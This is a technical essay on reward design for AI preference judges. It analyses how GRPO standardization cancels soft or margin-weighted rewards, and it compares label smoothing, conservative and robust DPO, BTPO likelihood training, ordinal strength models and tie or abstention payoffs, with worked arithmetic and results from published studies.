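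A judge that states how strongly it prefers a response can train another model to favor that response more when the preference is strong than when it is slight. Hong and colleagues used the stated strength as the difference in reward between two responses. For the binary judge, they used the inverse of its reasoning length instead, because long reasoning often signals an ambiguous comparison. The chat models trained with the six-verdict and two-verdict judges had almost the same length-corrected win rates, 31.9% and 31.6%, compared with 27.5% for a conventional reward model.

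None of these judges trained on the most contested pairs. The HelpSteer teams left out pairs whose ratings averaged near zero, and the filter with QwQ-32B probably removed many other disputed labels. The results show that judges can learn from graded rewards, but not how those rewards work when annotators split 3–2.

### Why standardization cancels the scaling

Suppose a judge produces eight rollouts on a pair with a 3–2 vote, and five of them name the majority's choice. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so the five rollouts get an advantage of 0.375/0.484 = +0.775 and the other three get −0.625/0.484 = −1.291. With soft rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is 0.525 and the standard deviation is 0.0968, so the advantages are again 0.075/0.0968 = +0.775 and −0.125/0.0968 = −1.291.

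The same thing happens with any reward that takes two values in a group. Let a share q of the rollouts earn the higher reward a for the labelled verdict, while the rest earn b. Then

mean = b + q(a − b)

standard deviation = (a − b)√(q(1 − q))

advantage of the labelled verdict = √((1 − q)/q)

advantage of the other verdict = −√(q/(1 − q))

The rewards a and b have dropped out, and with them everything about the vote. Only the judge's own split, q, remains.

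| Reward for majority and minority verdicts | Standardized advantages | Advantages without standardization |
|---|---|---|
| Binary: 1 and 0 | +0.775 and −1.291 | +0.375 and −0.625 |
| Soft: 0.6 and 0.4 | +0.775 and −1.291 | +0.075 and −0.125 |
| Margin-weighted: 0.2 and 0 | +0.775 and −1.291 | +0.075 and −0.125 |
| JudgeLRM's relation term: 2 and −1.5 | +0.775 and −1.291 | +1.313 and −2.188 |

Without standardization, the soft reward shrinks the update to one fifth of its binary size, matching the weight |2 × 0.6 − 1| = 0.2. Think-RM estimates the standard deviation by dividing by G − 1 instead of G, where G is the number of rollouts. This changes the standardized advantages to +0.725 and −1.208, again for every row. Many implementations also add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which matters only when the reward gap is similarly small.

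The exception is an exact tie, such as a 2–2 split among four annotators, where both verdicts earn 0.5 and the pair has no effect. A 51–49 split among a hundred annotators still produces a full-sized update. Under standard GRPO, a soft reward is therefore equivalent to a binary reward on the majority label with exact ties removed, so finding no difference between the two in an experiment is not evidence about whether soft rewards help.

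Standardizing rewards within a group partly preserves the effect of graded rewards, because they can take three or more values within the group. Rewards for ties and for stated probabilities can too. Suppose a JudgeLRM group has five correct rollouts and three wrong ones. One correct rollout matches GPT-4's scores exactly and earns 3.2, two come close and earn 2.6, and two are far off and earn 2.0. The wrong ones earn −1.5. After standardization, the correct rollouts receive +1.13, +0.82 and +0.52, and the wrong ones −1.27. The ranking among correct verdicts is preserved, so the judge still learns to give better scores, but the push away from the wrong winner is almost the same as under a binary reward.

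HelpSteer3's milder treatment of close pairs is more easily lost. Suppose five rollouts answer "Response 1 slightly better" and three answer "Response 2 slightly better". The comparison term alone gives them 0 and −1 if the label is "Response 1 slightly better", and −2 and −3 if it is "Response 1 much better". Both cases standardize to the same advantages, +0.775 and −1.291. The format penalty can also make the other reward terms negligible. If one rollout in eight breaks the format and loses 100 points, the standard deviation rises to about 33, and a one-point difference between two well-formed rollouts becomes an advantage gap of only 0.03.

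### Restoring the weights

Developers can drop the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. The soft reward then weights each pair by |2p̂ − 1| with no further change. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) dropped it in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, where they trained four chat models with a close relative of GRPO. Their rewards ranged from 0 to 1 and combined a checklist for each prompt, an overall score and automatic checks. Average scores over five benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. The comparison is with each model before training, so it shows that graded rewards work without standardization, but not that they work better without it.

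Not dividing by the standard deviation makes updates smaller overall, since the standard deviation of a binary reward is at most 0.5. This may matter little in practice, because AdamW, the optimizer HelpSteer3 used, rescales updates by their recent typical size. That rescaling mostly cancels a uniform shrinkage but keeps the differences between pairs. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch would also keep those differences.

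Another repair keeps the standardization and applies the weight afterwards:

Aᵢ = w × (rᵢ − mean) / std

This restores the vote's influence, but GRPO still inflates updates when nearly all rollouts agree. For example, if a pair has a 3–2 vote and 95% of the judge's rollouts already match the label, its weight of 0.2 is multiplied by GRPO's factor of 4.6 to give 0.92. A pair with a unanimous vote and evenly split rollouts gets 1 × 2 = 2. The contested pair therefore has almost half the influence of the unanimous one, although its vote weight is only a fifth as large.

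Weights applied to whole prompts are likely to change what a model learns. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) weights mathematics problems by difficulty, using a factor of k(1 − p*)^(k − 1). Here p* is the success rate the trained model should reach, and k is the number of attempts in which it should succeed at least once. For k = 4, the factor is 2.9 when p* is 10% and 0.004 when p* is 90%. On recent competition problems, models trained with k above 1 typically gained less single-attempt accuracy than unweighted models, but overtook them when allowed many attempts. The binary-reward experiments applied these weights through algorithms that do not standardize within groups.

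Developers can also sample contested pairs less often. If they draw a pair with a 3–2 vote one fifth as often as a unanimous one, it has the same average influence as if it were given a weight of 0.2 after standardization. Sampling takes less compute, because a weighted pair needs all eight rollouts for a fifth of the update. In a single pass through the data, however, it discards four out of five such pairs at random, which loses most of the variety that made them worth keeping.

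In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested two sampling schemes for DPO with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. One represented every preference equally, and the other showed strong preferences more often. Equal representation gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs, about eight percentage points above the nearest baseline that used neither scheme, but the model got more weak preferences right and fewer strong ones. When strong preferences were shown more often, the model had the best overall RewardBench score and predicted preference strength more accurately. A judge trained mostly on clear pairs may likewise do worse on close ones.

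Nearly all this evidence comes from training policies, the models that answer users, rather than judges. Standardization removes the scaling completely for a judge that answers A or B, because the judge has two possible rewards on each pair. It only weakens the scaling for a policy, whose rollouts are different responses that can earn many different rewards. The case for a repair is therefore stronger for judges than the policy experiments suggest, but it rests more on arithmetic than on experiments with trained judges.

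### What a strength rating measures

Strength ratings partly reflect the habits of the people who give them. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one company's annotators rated the general, science and coding pairs, and their ratings cluster around "better". Another company's annotators rated the multilingual pairs, and their ratings cluster near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to judge more firmly, but they also consider that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. If the difference comes from rating habits, weighting by strength would make multilingual pairs count for less because of who rated them.

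Chittepu and colleagues argue that people are poor at rating the strength of a preference on a numerical scale, and that annotators who agree on the better response may still give inconsistent scores. They propose asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger. The loss then replaces the fixed margin with a requirement that the stronger preference have a score difference at least as large as the weaker one's. Their main experiments derive these comparisons from existing AI scores, so they test the loss more than whether people find the question easier.

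Weights also help even when they aren't finely calibrated. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators who consider two responses tied mark the shorter one as slightly better, so the label on such a pair reflects a tie-breaking rule. With a binary reward, the judge learns this rule as strongly as it learns a real preference. Giving these pairs a weight of one third reduces this problem.

### What weights leave unchanged

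A positive weight, like the soft reward, leaves the best verdict on a pair unchanged, but it affects how fast the judge learns that verdict. Suppose a simple judge has one adjustable number for each pair and starts undecided. By the time it gives the majority verdict in 95% of rollouts on a unanimous pair, it will do so in about 75% of rollouts on a 3–2 pair with a weight of 0.2. If training stopped there, the judge would appear to hedge sensibly, but with more training both figures approach 100%, and the judge becomes falsely certain about the 3–2 pair.

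GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which can stop this drift. Matrenok and colleagues show that multiplying a prompt's binary reward has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the strength of its penalty by the same factor. For a soft reward without standardization, the optimum is

log(q/(1 − q)) = log(q₀/(1 − q₀)) + (2p̂ − 1)/β

where q₀ is the original model's rate of choosing A, q is the trained judge's rate, and β is the penalty strength. With β = 0.45, an undecided judge would settle at 61% for a 3–2 vote, 79% for 4–1 and 90% for 5–0, which is not far from the vote shares. But HelpSteer3's judge used β = 0.001. At that value even a 3–2 vote shifts the log-odds by 200, so the optimum is practical certainty. A large penalty would also tie the judge to the original model's mistakes, since the result depends on q₀.

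Weights can change a verdict indirectly when a judge applies one rule to many pairs. For example, a judge might respond only to length, with the short answer winning 3–2 on 60 pairs and the long answer winning 5–0 on 40. A binary reward on majority labels favours short answers by 60 to 40. A soft reward without standardization gives short answers a total advantage of 60 × 0.2 = 12 on the first group and long answers an advantage of 40 × 1 = 40 on the second, so the judge learns to prefer long answers on all 100 pairs. This matches the total vote, 320 to 180 for long answers, but contradicts the majority on all 60 contested pairs.

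When a question has a right answer, weighting by annotator agreement can be misleading. Suppose each annotator is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and either response is equally likely to be the better one. A 3–2 majority is then right 80% of the time. The difference in reward between the two verdicts should be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, but the soft reward gives only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

Shared errors make the weight harmful. If each annotator is right only 40% of the time, a 3–2 majority is right 40% of the time and a unanimous vote of five only 12%. Yet the weight |2p̂ − 1| gives the unanimous vote five times the influence of the split one. On the question about generators modulo n, five annotators who were all misled by the Sieve of Eratosthenes would produce a wrong label with the maximum weight of 1.

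## Label smoothing and training on the likelihood of the votes

Weights only slow a judge's drift towards certainty, but label smoothing, an older remedy for overconfidence, can stop it. Label smoothing replaces a label of 1 with 1 − ε and a label of 0 with ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.1. It works on models trained with cross-entropy to predict a probability, but it does almost nothing for a judge trained with a reward for its verdict.

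### Why smoothing needs a probability

Suppose a conventional reward model scores the labelled winner of a pair g points above the loser. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it then predicts that an annotator will prefer the labelled winner with probability P = σ(g). The smoothed loss is

Loss = −(1 − ε) log P − ε log(1 − P)

This loss is lowest at P = 1 − ε, where the score gap is log((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 0.1, the gap stops growing at about 2.2. Without smoothing, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so a model that can fit each pair separately will widen the gap without limit.

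The same change to a verdict reward gives 0.9 for matching the label and 0.1 for missing it. If 60% of annotators prefer response A, verdict A earns 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 on average and verdict B earns 0.42, instead of 0.60 and 0.40. In general, if a share p of annotators prefer A, smoothing shrinks the difference between the two verdicts from 2p − 1 to (1 − 2ε)(2p − 1). The sign stays the same for any ε below one half, so the judge still does best by always siding with the majority. Standard GRPO removes even the shrinkage, because standardizing a two-valued reward cancels any rescaling.

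The two cases differ because the cross-entropy penalty for misplaced certainty has no upper limit. As P approaches 1, the ε term eventually increases the loss by more than the other term reduces it. A verdict reward applies the same penalty to every mismatch, so the judge never reaches a point where becoming more certain lowers its expected reward.

Even with cross-entropy, a fixed ε applies the same smoothing to contested and clear pairs. If developers record only the majority's choice, ε = 0.1 gives both a 3–2 pair and a 5–0 pair a target of 0.9, although the vote shares are 0.6 and 1. If they record single votes, plain cross-entropy already has the right optimum. Across many similar pairs that split 60–40 for A, the 40% of labels favoring B keep the optimal prediction at 0.60, and smoothing with ε = 0.1 moves it to 0.58.

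Smoothing single votes is meant to make training less noisy. In *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024) show that the gradient from one vote is unbiased when ε = 0 and has no variance when ε = 0.5, since both possible votes then give the same target. They propose a larger ε for less certain labels. Their method groups pairs by the model's confidence and sets each group's ε to the rate at which labels contradict the model's predictions. This gives contested pairs softer targets, but the model's predictions understate every majority, settling at 0.82 for a 90–10 preference and 0.52 for a 60–40 preference. In simulations with few examples per parameter, varying ε by pair gave a lower average test loss than no smoothing, though the simulated learner received the true value of p for each example.

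### Conservative and robust DPO

Smoothing entered preference training through DPO, which has no separate scores and computes P from how much more the trained model favours the labelled winner than the original model did. Eric Mitchell proposed a smoothed version, conservative DPO, in 2023, and Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed an alternative. Let L = −log P be the loss for the recorded label and L′ = −log(1 − P) the loss for the reversed label. Then

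Conservative DPO: (1 − ε)L + εL′

Robust DPO: [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

Conservative DPO adds the loss for the reversed label, which makes the model less confident in every preference. Robust DPO subtracts that loss instead, and if each label is flipped independently with probability ε, the robust loss equals, on average, the loss that clean labels would have given.

Suppose A is better on a large set of similar pairs, but 10% of the labels wrongly name B. The best prediction for A under plain DPO is 0.90, the share of labels that name A. With ε = 0.1, it is 0.82 under conservative DPO and 1 under robust DPO, which matches the result of plain DPO on clean labels. But if the 10% are people who prefer B, the correct prediction is 0.90, so conservative DPO's is too low and robust DPO's is too high.

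A drawback of robust DPO is that it keeps pushing the model toward a label however high P already is. The strength of the push is 1 − P for plain DPO, 1 − P − ε for conservative DPO and 1 − P + ε/(1 − 2ε) for robust DPO. The conservative push falls to zero at P = 1 − ε and then reverses. With ε = 0.1, the robust push is still 0.125 when P reaches 1, even if the label is wrong. Robust DPO therefore depends on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones across similar pairs, and it gives no protection if the model memorizes each pair separately. It also needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as plain DPO needs with clean labels, which is about 1.6 times as much at a 10% error rate and 25 times at 40%.

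Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the preference labels at random, then trained a small model, GPT-2 Large, to continue film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier scored the results from 0 to 1. Plain DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, which matched plain DPO on clean labels. The team also used each loss to train a reward model, then trained a policy on that model's scores. These policies scored 0.78 with the plain loss, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.94 with the robust loss. Label smoothing, which the conservative loss applies, therefore helped the reward model but hurt DPO. The test suits the robust loss, which assumes that labels are flipped at random. In a dialogue test with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, win rate over the starting model improved by 45.8% with plain DPO, 39.2% with conservative DPO and 51.2% with robust DPO.

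Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists both versions as options in the company's widely used training library. For each, the developer sets one label-noise probability, between 0 and 0.5, for the whole dataset. One number can hardly suit both an arithmetic question with a few careless labels and a question of taste on which no label is wrong.

### Bringing likelihood back to a judge that reasons

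A reasoning judge normally produces text instead of the score gap that these losses need. Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization (BTPO; Feng et al., version dated March 2026) trains such a judge on the likelihood of the recorded preferences. The judge reads each response on its own and writes an assessment. BTPO then prompts the judge with a question such as "Is this response good?" and uses its probability of answering "Yes" as the score.

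A preference dataset records which response won, but not the reasoning behind the choice. Feng and colleagues therefore treat the reasoning as a latent variable, an unobserved step that the likelihood has to average over. Let p⁺ be the probability of "Yes" for the labelled winner, averaged over all the reasoning the judge might write, and p⁻ the same average for the loser. The predicted preference is a ratio of these expectations:

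P = p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻)

Suppose two pieces of reasoning about the winner lead to "Yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, while two about the loser both lead to 0.2. The averages are 0.6 and 0.2, so P is 0.75. Taking the ratio separately for each combination and then averaging would give 0.71. Models with latent variables often train on an average of logarithms, which is a lower bound on the logarithm of an average. That bound works for the numerator here but runs the wrong way for the denominator, so Feng and colleagues estimate the gradient of the loss, −log P, directly:

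∇Loss = −(1 − P) × (∇log p⁺ − ∇log p⁻)

The bracketed term raises the winner's chance of a "Yes" and lowers the loser's. The factor 1 − P, which the paper calls the misalignment weight, is the probability that the judge currently gives to the labelled loser. It is 0.25 in the example and grows as the judge's prediction moves further from the label.

To estimate the bracket, the system samples four pieces of reasoning per response and weights each one by its share of the summed "Yes" probabilities. In the two-sample example, the winner's shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The update makes high-share reasoning more likely for the winner and less likely for the loser, and also adjusts the "Yes" probabilities.

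Feng and colleagues use these shares as rewards in GRPO. Their formula standardizes the rewards, so "Yes" probabilities of 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58 produce the same advantages as 0.80, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.40. The update to the reasoning therefore only approximates the likelihood gradient. The misalignment weight has to multiply the advantages after standardization, because standardization would otherwise cancel it too.

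This weight stops the judge from becoming falsely certain. On a set of similar 60–40 pairs labelled with single votes, 60% of the labels push P up with weight 1 − P, and 40% push it down with weight P. The pushes balance when 0.6(1 − P) = 0.4P, so the judge's best prediction is P = 0.6, the annotators' actual split. With equal weights, the majority's push would always be stronger and P would climb towards 1, as it does under a verdict reward.

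### What BTPO achieved

Feng and colleagues trained four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets:

- 20,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data,
- 14,407 pairs on following complex instructions,
- 16,252 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems.

They compared BTPO with a conventional Bradley-Terry reward model, with GRAM, which compares two responses without reasoning, and with two judges trained by GRPO on right-or-wrong rewards. One GRPO judge compared the responses side by side, and the other scored them separately. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs, averaged over the four base models.

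| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 67.9 | 59.5 | 79.6 |
| GRAM | 68.0 | 51.0 | 75.2 |
| GRPO, side by side | 63.6 | 51.7 | 51.0 |
| GRPO, separate scores | 57.2 | 50.0 | 52.7 |
| BTPO | 70.4 | 61.4 | 84.7 |

BTPO beat the conventional reward model in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, though the averages combine large and small gains, and the paper's figures for one model differ slightly between two tables.

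The comparison with GRPO is much less informative. The GRPO judges scored close to chance on mathematics, where other teams have trained judges successfully with right-or-wrong rewards. Feng and colleagues gave their models no preliminary training on the output format. They counted any accuracy below 50% as 50%, and they attribute such scores mostly to formatting errors. BTPO avoids these errors because the system reads off a probability, so the judge never has to format a verdict. To rule out formatting as the explanation, the team also tested RM-R1, a published judge trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning. It scored only 55.0% on the mathematics pairs. This supports their case, although the prompts may also have suited RM-R1 badly.

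Removing BTPO's misalignment weight lowered the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 70.5% to 59.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness, from 61.4% to 58.5% on instructions, and from 81.6% to 62.1% on mathematics. The largest drop was on mathematics, where people have little reason to disagree, so most of the weight's benefit probably comes from something other than modeling split votes more accurately.

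### Hard pairs and mislabelled pairs get the same weight

Feng and colleagues argue that without the weight, training overfits to pairs the judge already has right and neglects the ones it has wrong. Using the weight is good advice if the labels are correct. The table shows how strongly one label pushes the log-odds of the labelled winner under different objectives, with ε = 0.1 where it applies. The last column assumes a large group of rollouts. The overall scale depends on the learning rate, so values should be compared within each column.

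| Probability the judge gives the labelled winner | Likelihood | Conservative | Robust | Binary reward, standard GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.075 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.175 | 0.22 |

When a judge is 95% confident, plain likelihood gives a label that contradicts it 19 times the weight of one that agrees, while standard GRPO weights the two equally. The judge might give the labelled winner 5% because the question is hard and the judge is wrong, or because the annotator carelessly chose 398 over 408 as the answer to 17 × 24. BTPO gives the pair a weight of 0.95 in either case.

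The harm this does depends on whether the judge can tell mislabelled pairs from correctly labelled ones. If 10% of the labels on arithmetic questions are wrong and the judge can't tell which, it learns to give the right answer a probability of 90% and still picks it every time. A judge that memorizes pairs will learn the wrong labels fastest, because they carry the largest weights. BTPO makes two passes through the data, so its judge has some opportunity to memorize pairs. Likelihood training does not correct errors that annotators share, because a judge that matches their split also repeats their mistakes.

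Other methods weight such pairs the opposite way. *ROPO* (2024), a robust variant of DPO, shrinks the update when the model's own predictions suggest that a label is doubtful. This protects a model that is already right, but it also slows the correction of a model that is wrong. Huang and colleagues' variable smoothing falls in between, with a weight of 1 − P − ε. But if the model's 95% predictions are correct 95% of the time, ε is only 0.05 for those pairs, and a label that contradicts such a prediction still has a weight of 0.90.

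The BTPO paper doesn't test any of this. Feng and colleagues added no wrong labels, did not compare P with real vote splits, and reported only accuracy. Their helpfulness and harmlessness data come closest to a test. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites an estimate that 25–30% of the labels in the full dataset are noise. But the test pairs come from the same source, so a judge gains accuracy by reproducing the annotators' mistakes as well as by judging well. If 25–30% of the test labels were wrong at random, a perfect judge would score 70–75%, and the best BTPO judge scored 72.2%.

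Im and Li also flipped labels deliberately while training Llama models with DPO and two related losses. Accuracy held up at higher rates of flipped labels when the model's internal representations clearly separated the two kinds of example. Pairs of near-equal responses are probably poorly separated. On such pairs, a likelihood-trained judge keeps receiving pushes of about 0.5 in both directions, so it would need many similar pairs to average them out.

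### Likelihoods for ordered feedback

Annotators often say how much better a response is, and a likelihood can use that too. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, fit such a likelihood to conventional reward models, not to judges that reason. The difference between the two scores, s, lies on a line that thresholds divide into seven ordered levels, from "B much better" through "about equal" to "A much better". The probability of a level with lower threshold a and upper threshold b is

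P(level) = σ(b − s) − σ(a − s)

Training adjusts the thresholds along with the scores. If the "about equal" band runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and the score difference is 1, the model predicts that 62% of annotators will prefer A, 20% will call the responses equal and 18% will prefer B. But with the margin and scaled losses, developers must choose the numbers for each level by hand. They must also do this with a third loss, "soft label", which is label smoothing by preference strength. Its targets might run from 0.65 for a negligible preference to 0.95 for a strong one, in which case training stops widening the score gap at 0.6 and 2.9 respectively.

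The team trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The best version of the method, with thresholds symmetrical around zero, had the highest average in three of six comparisons on RewardBench and four of six on RM-Bench. With Llama on HelpSteer2, it scored 84.3% on RewardBench, against 80.2% for the margin loss, 75.7% for the scaled loss and 72.2% for soft labels. With Mistral, the scaled loss scored higher than this version on RewardBench with both datasets.

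On the pairs it got wrong, the ordinal model scored the worse response an average of 0.5 points higher than the better one, compared with 3.8 points for a plain Bradley-Terry model. Part of this difference may be one of scale, because a penalty on large thresholds holds down the ordinal model's scores.

Afsharrad and colleagues then corrupted the HelpSteer2 labels in two ways and retrained the Llama model. They either moved a label one level up or down or replaced it with a level drawn at random. The table gives the average RewardBench score.

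| Share of labels corrupted | Moved one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

The method appears almost unaffected by one-level shifts in the ratings, but these shifts never turn a preference for A into a preference for B. For example, "slightly better" becomes either "about equal" or "better". The test shows that the model is robust to imprecise strength ratings, which is useful because rating habits vary so much, but it doesn't show that the model is robust to labels that pick the wrong winner.

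Random replacement can reverse a preference, because three of the seven levels favour the other response. Corrupting 25% of the labels therefore reverses about 11% of the clear preferences. Compared with training on clean labels, the score at that rate went from 65.4% to 65.5% on RM-Bench but fell by almost four points on RewardBench. Afsharrad and colleagues nonetheless describe performance as matching the clean baseline. They tested noise only on their own method, so the results can't show whether an ordered likelihood resists wrong labels better than a binary one. The errors were also independent, unlike mistakes that many annotators share.

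A single score difference limits what this kind of model can express about a contested pair. Suppose half the annotators find the short answer about necklaces much better and half find the long one much better. The symmetrical model fits those votes best with s = 0, the same value it would give two nearly identical answers. With typical thresholds, it would predict mostly ties and slight preferences, although no annotator gave either.

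## Tie and abstention verdicts

A judge that can only answer A or B has to pick a winner even when there isn't one. Some developers therefore allow a third verdict, which can be a tie, meaning the responses are equally good, or an abstention, meaning the judge can't tell which is better. Two coding answers that differ only in their variable names are a tie, and a good judge can be confident of that. If one response gives 17 × 24 as 408 and the other as 398, a tie is wrong, but a judge that can't do the multiplication should abstain. The necklace question fits neither verdict well, because a judge may know that 55% of people prefer the short answer, and few of those people would call the two answers equal.

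Developers can check a tie verdict against the annotators' votes if the annotators were allowed to vote for a tie. They can't check an abstention this way, so they must decide in advance how much reward it earns.

### Ties as labels

The simplest reward treats a tie as a third label and is 1 if the verdict matches the recorded label and 0 if not. If the label is one random annotator's vote, a verdict's average reward is the share of annotators who gave it. The judge therefore does best by giving the most common answer, which is A when 40% vote for A, 35% for a tie and 25% for B. When annotators split evenly between A and B and nobody votes for a tie, a tie verdict gets no reward. This reward therefore teaches the judge to recognise near-equal responses but not differences in taste. It also needs data with tie votes, which the HelpSteer annotation forms didn't allow.

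Developers could instead give half credit when exactly one of the verdict and the label is a tie. In the 40–35–25 example, verdict A then earns 0.575 on average and a tie verdict earns 0.675. A tie is the best verdict whenever neither response has more than half of the votes. This is the earlier graded reward on a three-point scale, so the best verdict is again the median vote. On a 55–45 pair without tie votes, the median is still A.

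*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats a tie as a third verdict and rewards it like the other two. The team trained Qwen models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters by imitation, then DPO, then GRPO. In the GRPO stage, a comparison earns 2 points if the verdict (A, B or tie) agrees with two reference scores and 0 if not. A tie is correct when the scores are equal. Ties made up 1.1% of the 100,000 source records and 3.9% of the 7,900 that the team sampled from them. On such data, a judge that never calls a tie would lose at most 3.9% of the available reward. A judge that rarely calls ties would also have few chances to learn when to call them, because GRPO can reinforce a tie only if it appears in at least one rollout. If a judge calls a tie in 3.9% of its rollouts, only 27% of groups of eight will contain one.

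The GRPO stage seemed to help with ties. On the team's own benchmark, it raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the labels from 68.9% to 71.5%. Recall, averaged equally over A, B and tie, rose much more, from 57.4% to 66.9%. Much of the recall gain probably came from ties, which are rare and so count for little of the overall agreement but a third of the average recall. The stage also rewarded accurate scores and consistency between the judge's long and short outputs, so the tie reward may not explain the whole gain.

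The e-commerce company Shopee added 6,000 tie-labelled samples when it trained a judge with GRPO on the same three verdicts. According to *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), the judge recognised 98.8% of ties in an in-house test, compared with 51.2% for an earlier kind of reward model. Extra examples may well solve the problem of rare ties, but the rate of false ties also matters, because a judge that called every pair a tie would score 100% on this measure.

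### A fixed payoff for abstaining

For abstentions, the usual design pays 1 for a match, 0 for a miss and a fixed amount t for abstaining. If a share p of annotators prefer A, verdict A earns p on average, verdict B earns 1 − p and abstaining earns t. The judge should therefore abstain when

max(p, 1 − p) < t

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. With t = 0.6, the judge should abstain on a pair with 55% agreement, because choosing the majority's response would earn only 0.55. At 70% and 95% agreement, it should choose the majority's response. Unlike a margin weight, this payoff changes which verdict is best on a contested pair.

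A judge has no access to p, so in practice it compares t with its own chance of matching the label. That chance may be low because people disagree or because the judge doesn't understand the question, and the payoff is the same in both cases.

Abstention rewards designed for question answering can fail when developers reuse them for judges. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a common scheme that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under this scheme, a model gains by abstaining only if its chance of being right is below one half. That works for open questions, where a guess may have a 10% chance of being right, but the likelier of two verdicts always has a chance of at least one half, so a judge would never gain by abstaining. *TIAR* also describes a method that gives 2t − 1 for abstaining, which is equivalent to a reward of t when right answers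 score 1 and wrong ones score 0. For t = 0.6, the abstention reward is 0.2.

The threshold also depends on the kind of label. If developers record the majority of five votes instead of a single vote, verdict A matches the label with probability greater than p. With t = 0.6, the judge then does best by choosing A whenever more than about 55.4% of people prefer it. If the label records the majority of a very large crowd, A always matches, and the judge never gains by abstaining. Developers who want t to mean the share of people who agree should use single votes or the soft reward.

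*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) shows a similar effect in models that answer questions and are rewarded by an AI judge. The reward for "I don't know" was 0.85. If a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, a model should have answered only when it was at least 85% sure. Yet the trained models abstained on 5–19% of questions and answered 18–33% wrongly. A lenient judge makes a guess more likely to be rewarded, as a majority label does. When a stricter threshold made one of the judges accept fewer answers, abstentions rose to 61–63% and wrong answers fell to 3–4%.

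### How standardization removes the threshold

Standard GRPO can undo the threshold rule even when the payoffs are right. Suppose that in a group of rollouts a share q choose A and the rest abstain, and that one sampled vote determines all their rewards. If the vote is for A, the A verdicts earn 1 and the abstentions earn t. If it is for B, the A verdicts earn 0 and the abstentions still earn t. Each group contains only two reward values, so standardization cancels the gap between them, a result that *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) also derives for right-or-wrong rewards. An A verdict gets √((1 − q)/q) after a vote for A and the negative of that after a vote for B. On average it gets

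(2p − 1)√((1 − q)/q)

The payoff t no longer appears, and this average is positive whenever p is above one half. Without standardization, the two advantages are (1 − q)(1 − t) and −(1 − q)t, and their average is

(1 − q)(p − t)

which changes sign at p = t, as the threshold rule requires.

The table shows the average advantage of an A verdict when five of eight rollouts choose A, three abstain and t is 0.6.

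| Share of annotators who prefer A | Best choice | One vote, standardized | One vote, not standardized | Average of five votes, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Abstain | +0.08 | −0.02 | −0.12 |
| 70% | A | +0.31 | +0.04 | +0.28 |
| 95% | A | +0.70 | +0.13 | +0.76 |

Standardization with a single vote pushes the judge towards A on the 55% pair, where it should abstain. Scoring against the average of several votes avoids this. Verdict A then earns the vote share p̂ and an abstention earns t, so A gets a positive advantage only when p̂ is above t. Standardization still removes the size of the difference but keeps its sign. With five votes and t = 0.6, the judge switches from abstaining to A at about 59%.

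Three votes are too few for this purpose. A 2–1 vote gives A a reward of 0.67, which is above 0.6, and when each vote has a 55% chance of favouring A, at least two of three votes favour A 57% of the time. Developers must also average the rewards before standardizing them, because averaging already standardized advantages gives the same result as using single votes.

The payoff t still has some influence while a few rollouts choose B, because the group then has three reward values. With four A verdicts, one B verdict and three abstentions on the 55% pair, single votes give average advantages of +0.03 for A, −0.42 for B and +0.10 for abstention. Abstention gains the most, but B's large negative advantage soon removes it from the groups. After that, A gains at the expense of abstention.

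*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) reports the same shift for a reward that penalises errors. The reward was meant to make a simple simulated model answer only when its chance of being right was above 81.8%, but under GRPO the threshold settled at 50%. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) notes that this happens when few rollouts answer. In question answering, a group with many attempts usually contains both right and wrong ones, so it keeps three reward values, for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. On any one pair, a judge's A verdicts all match the vote or all miss it, so the judge is exposed to the shift whenever no rollout chooses B.

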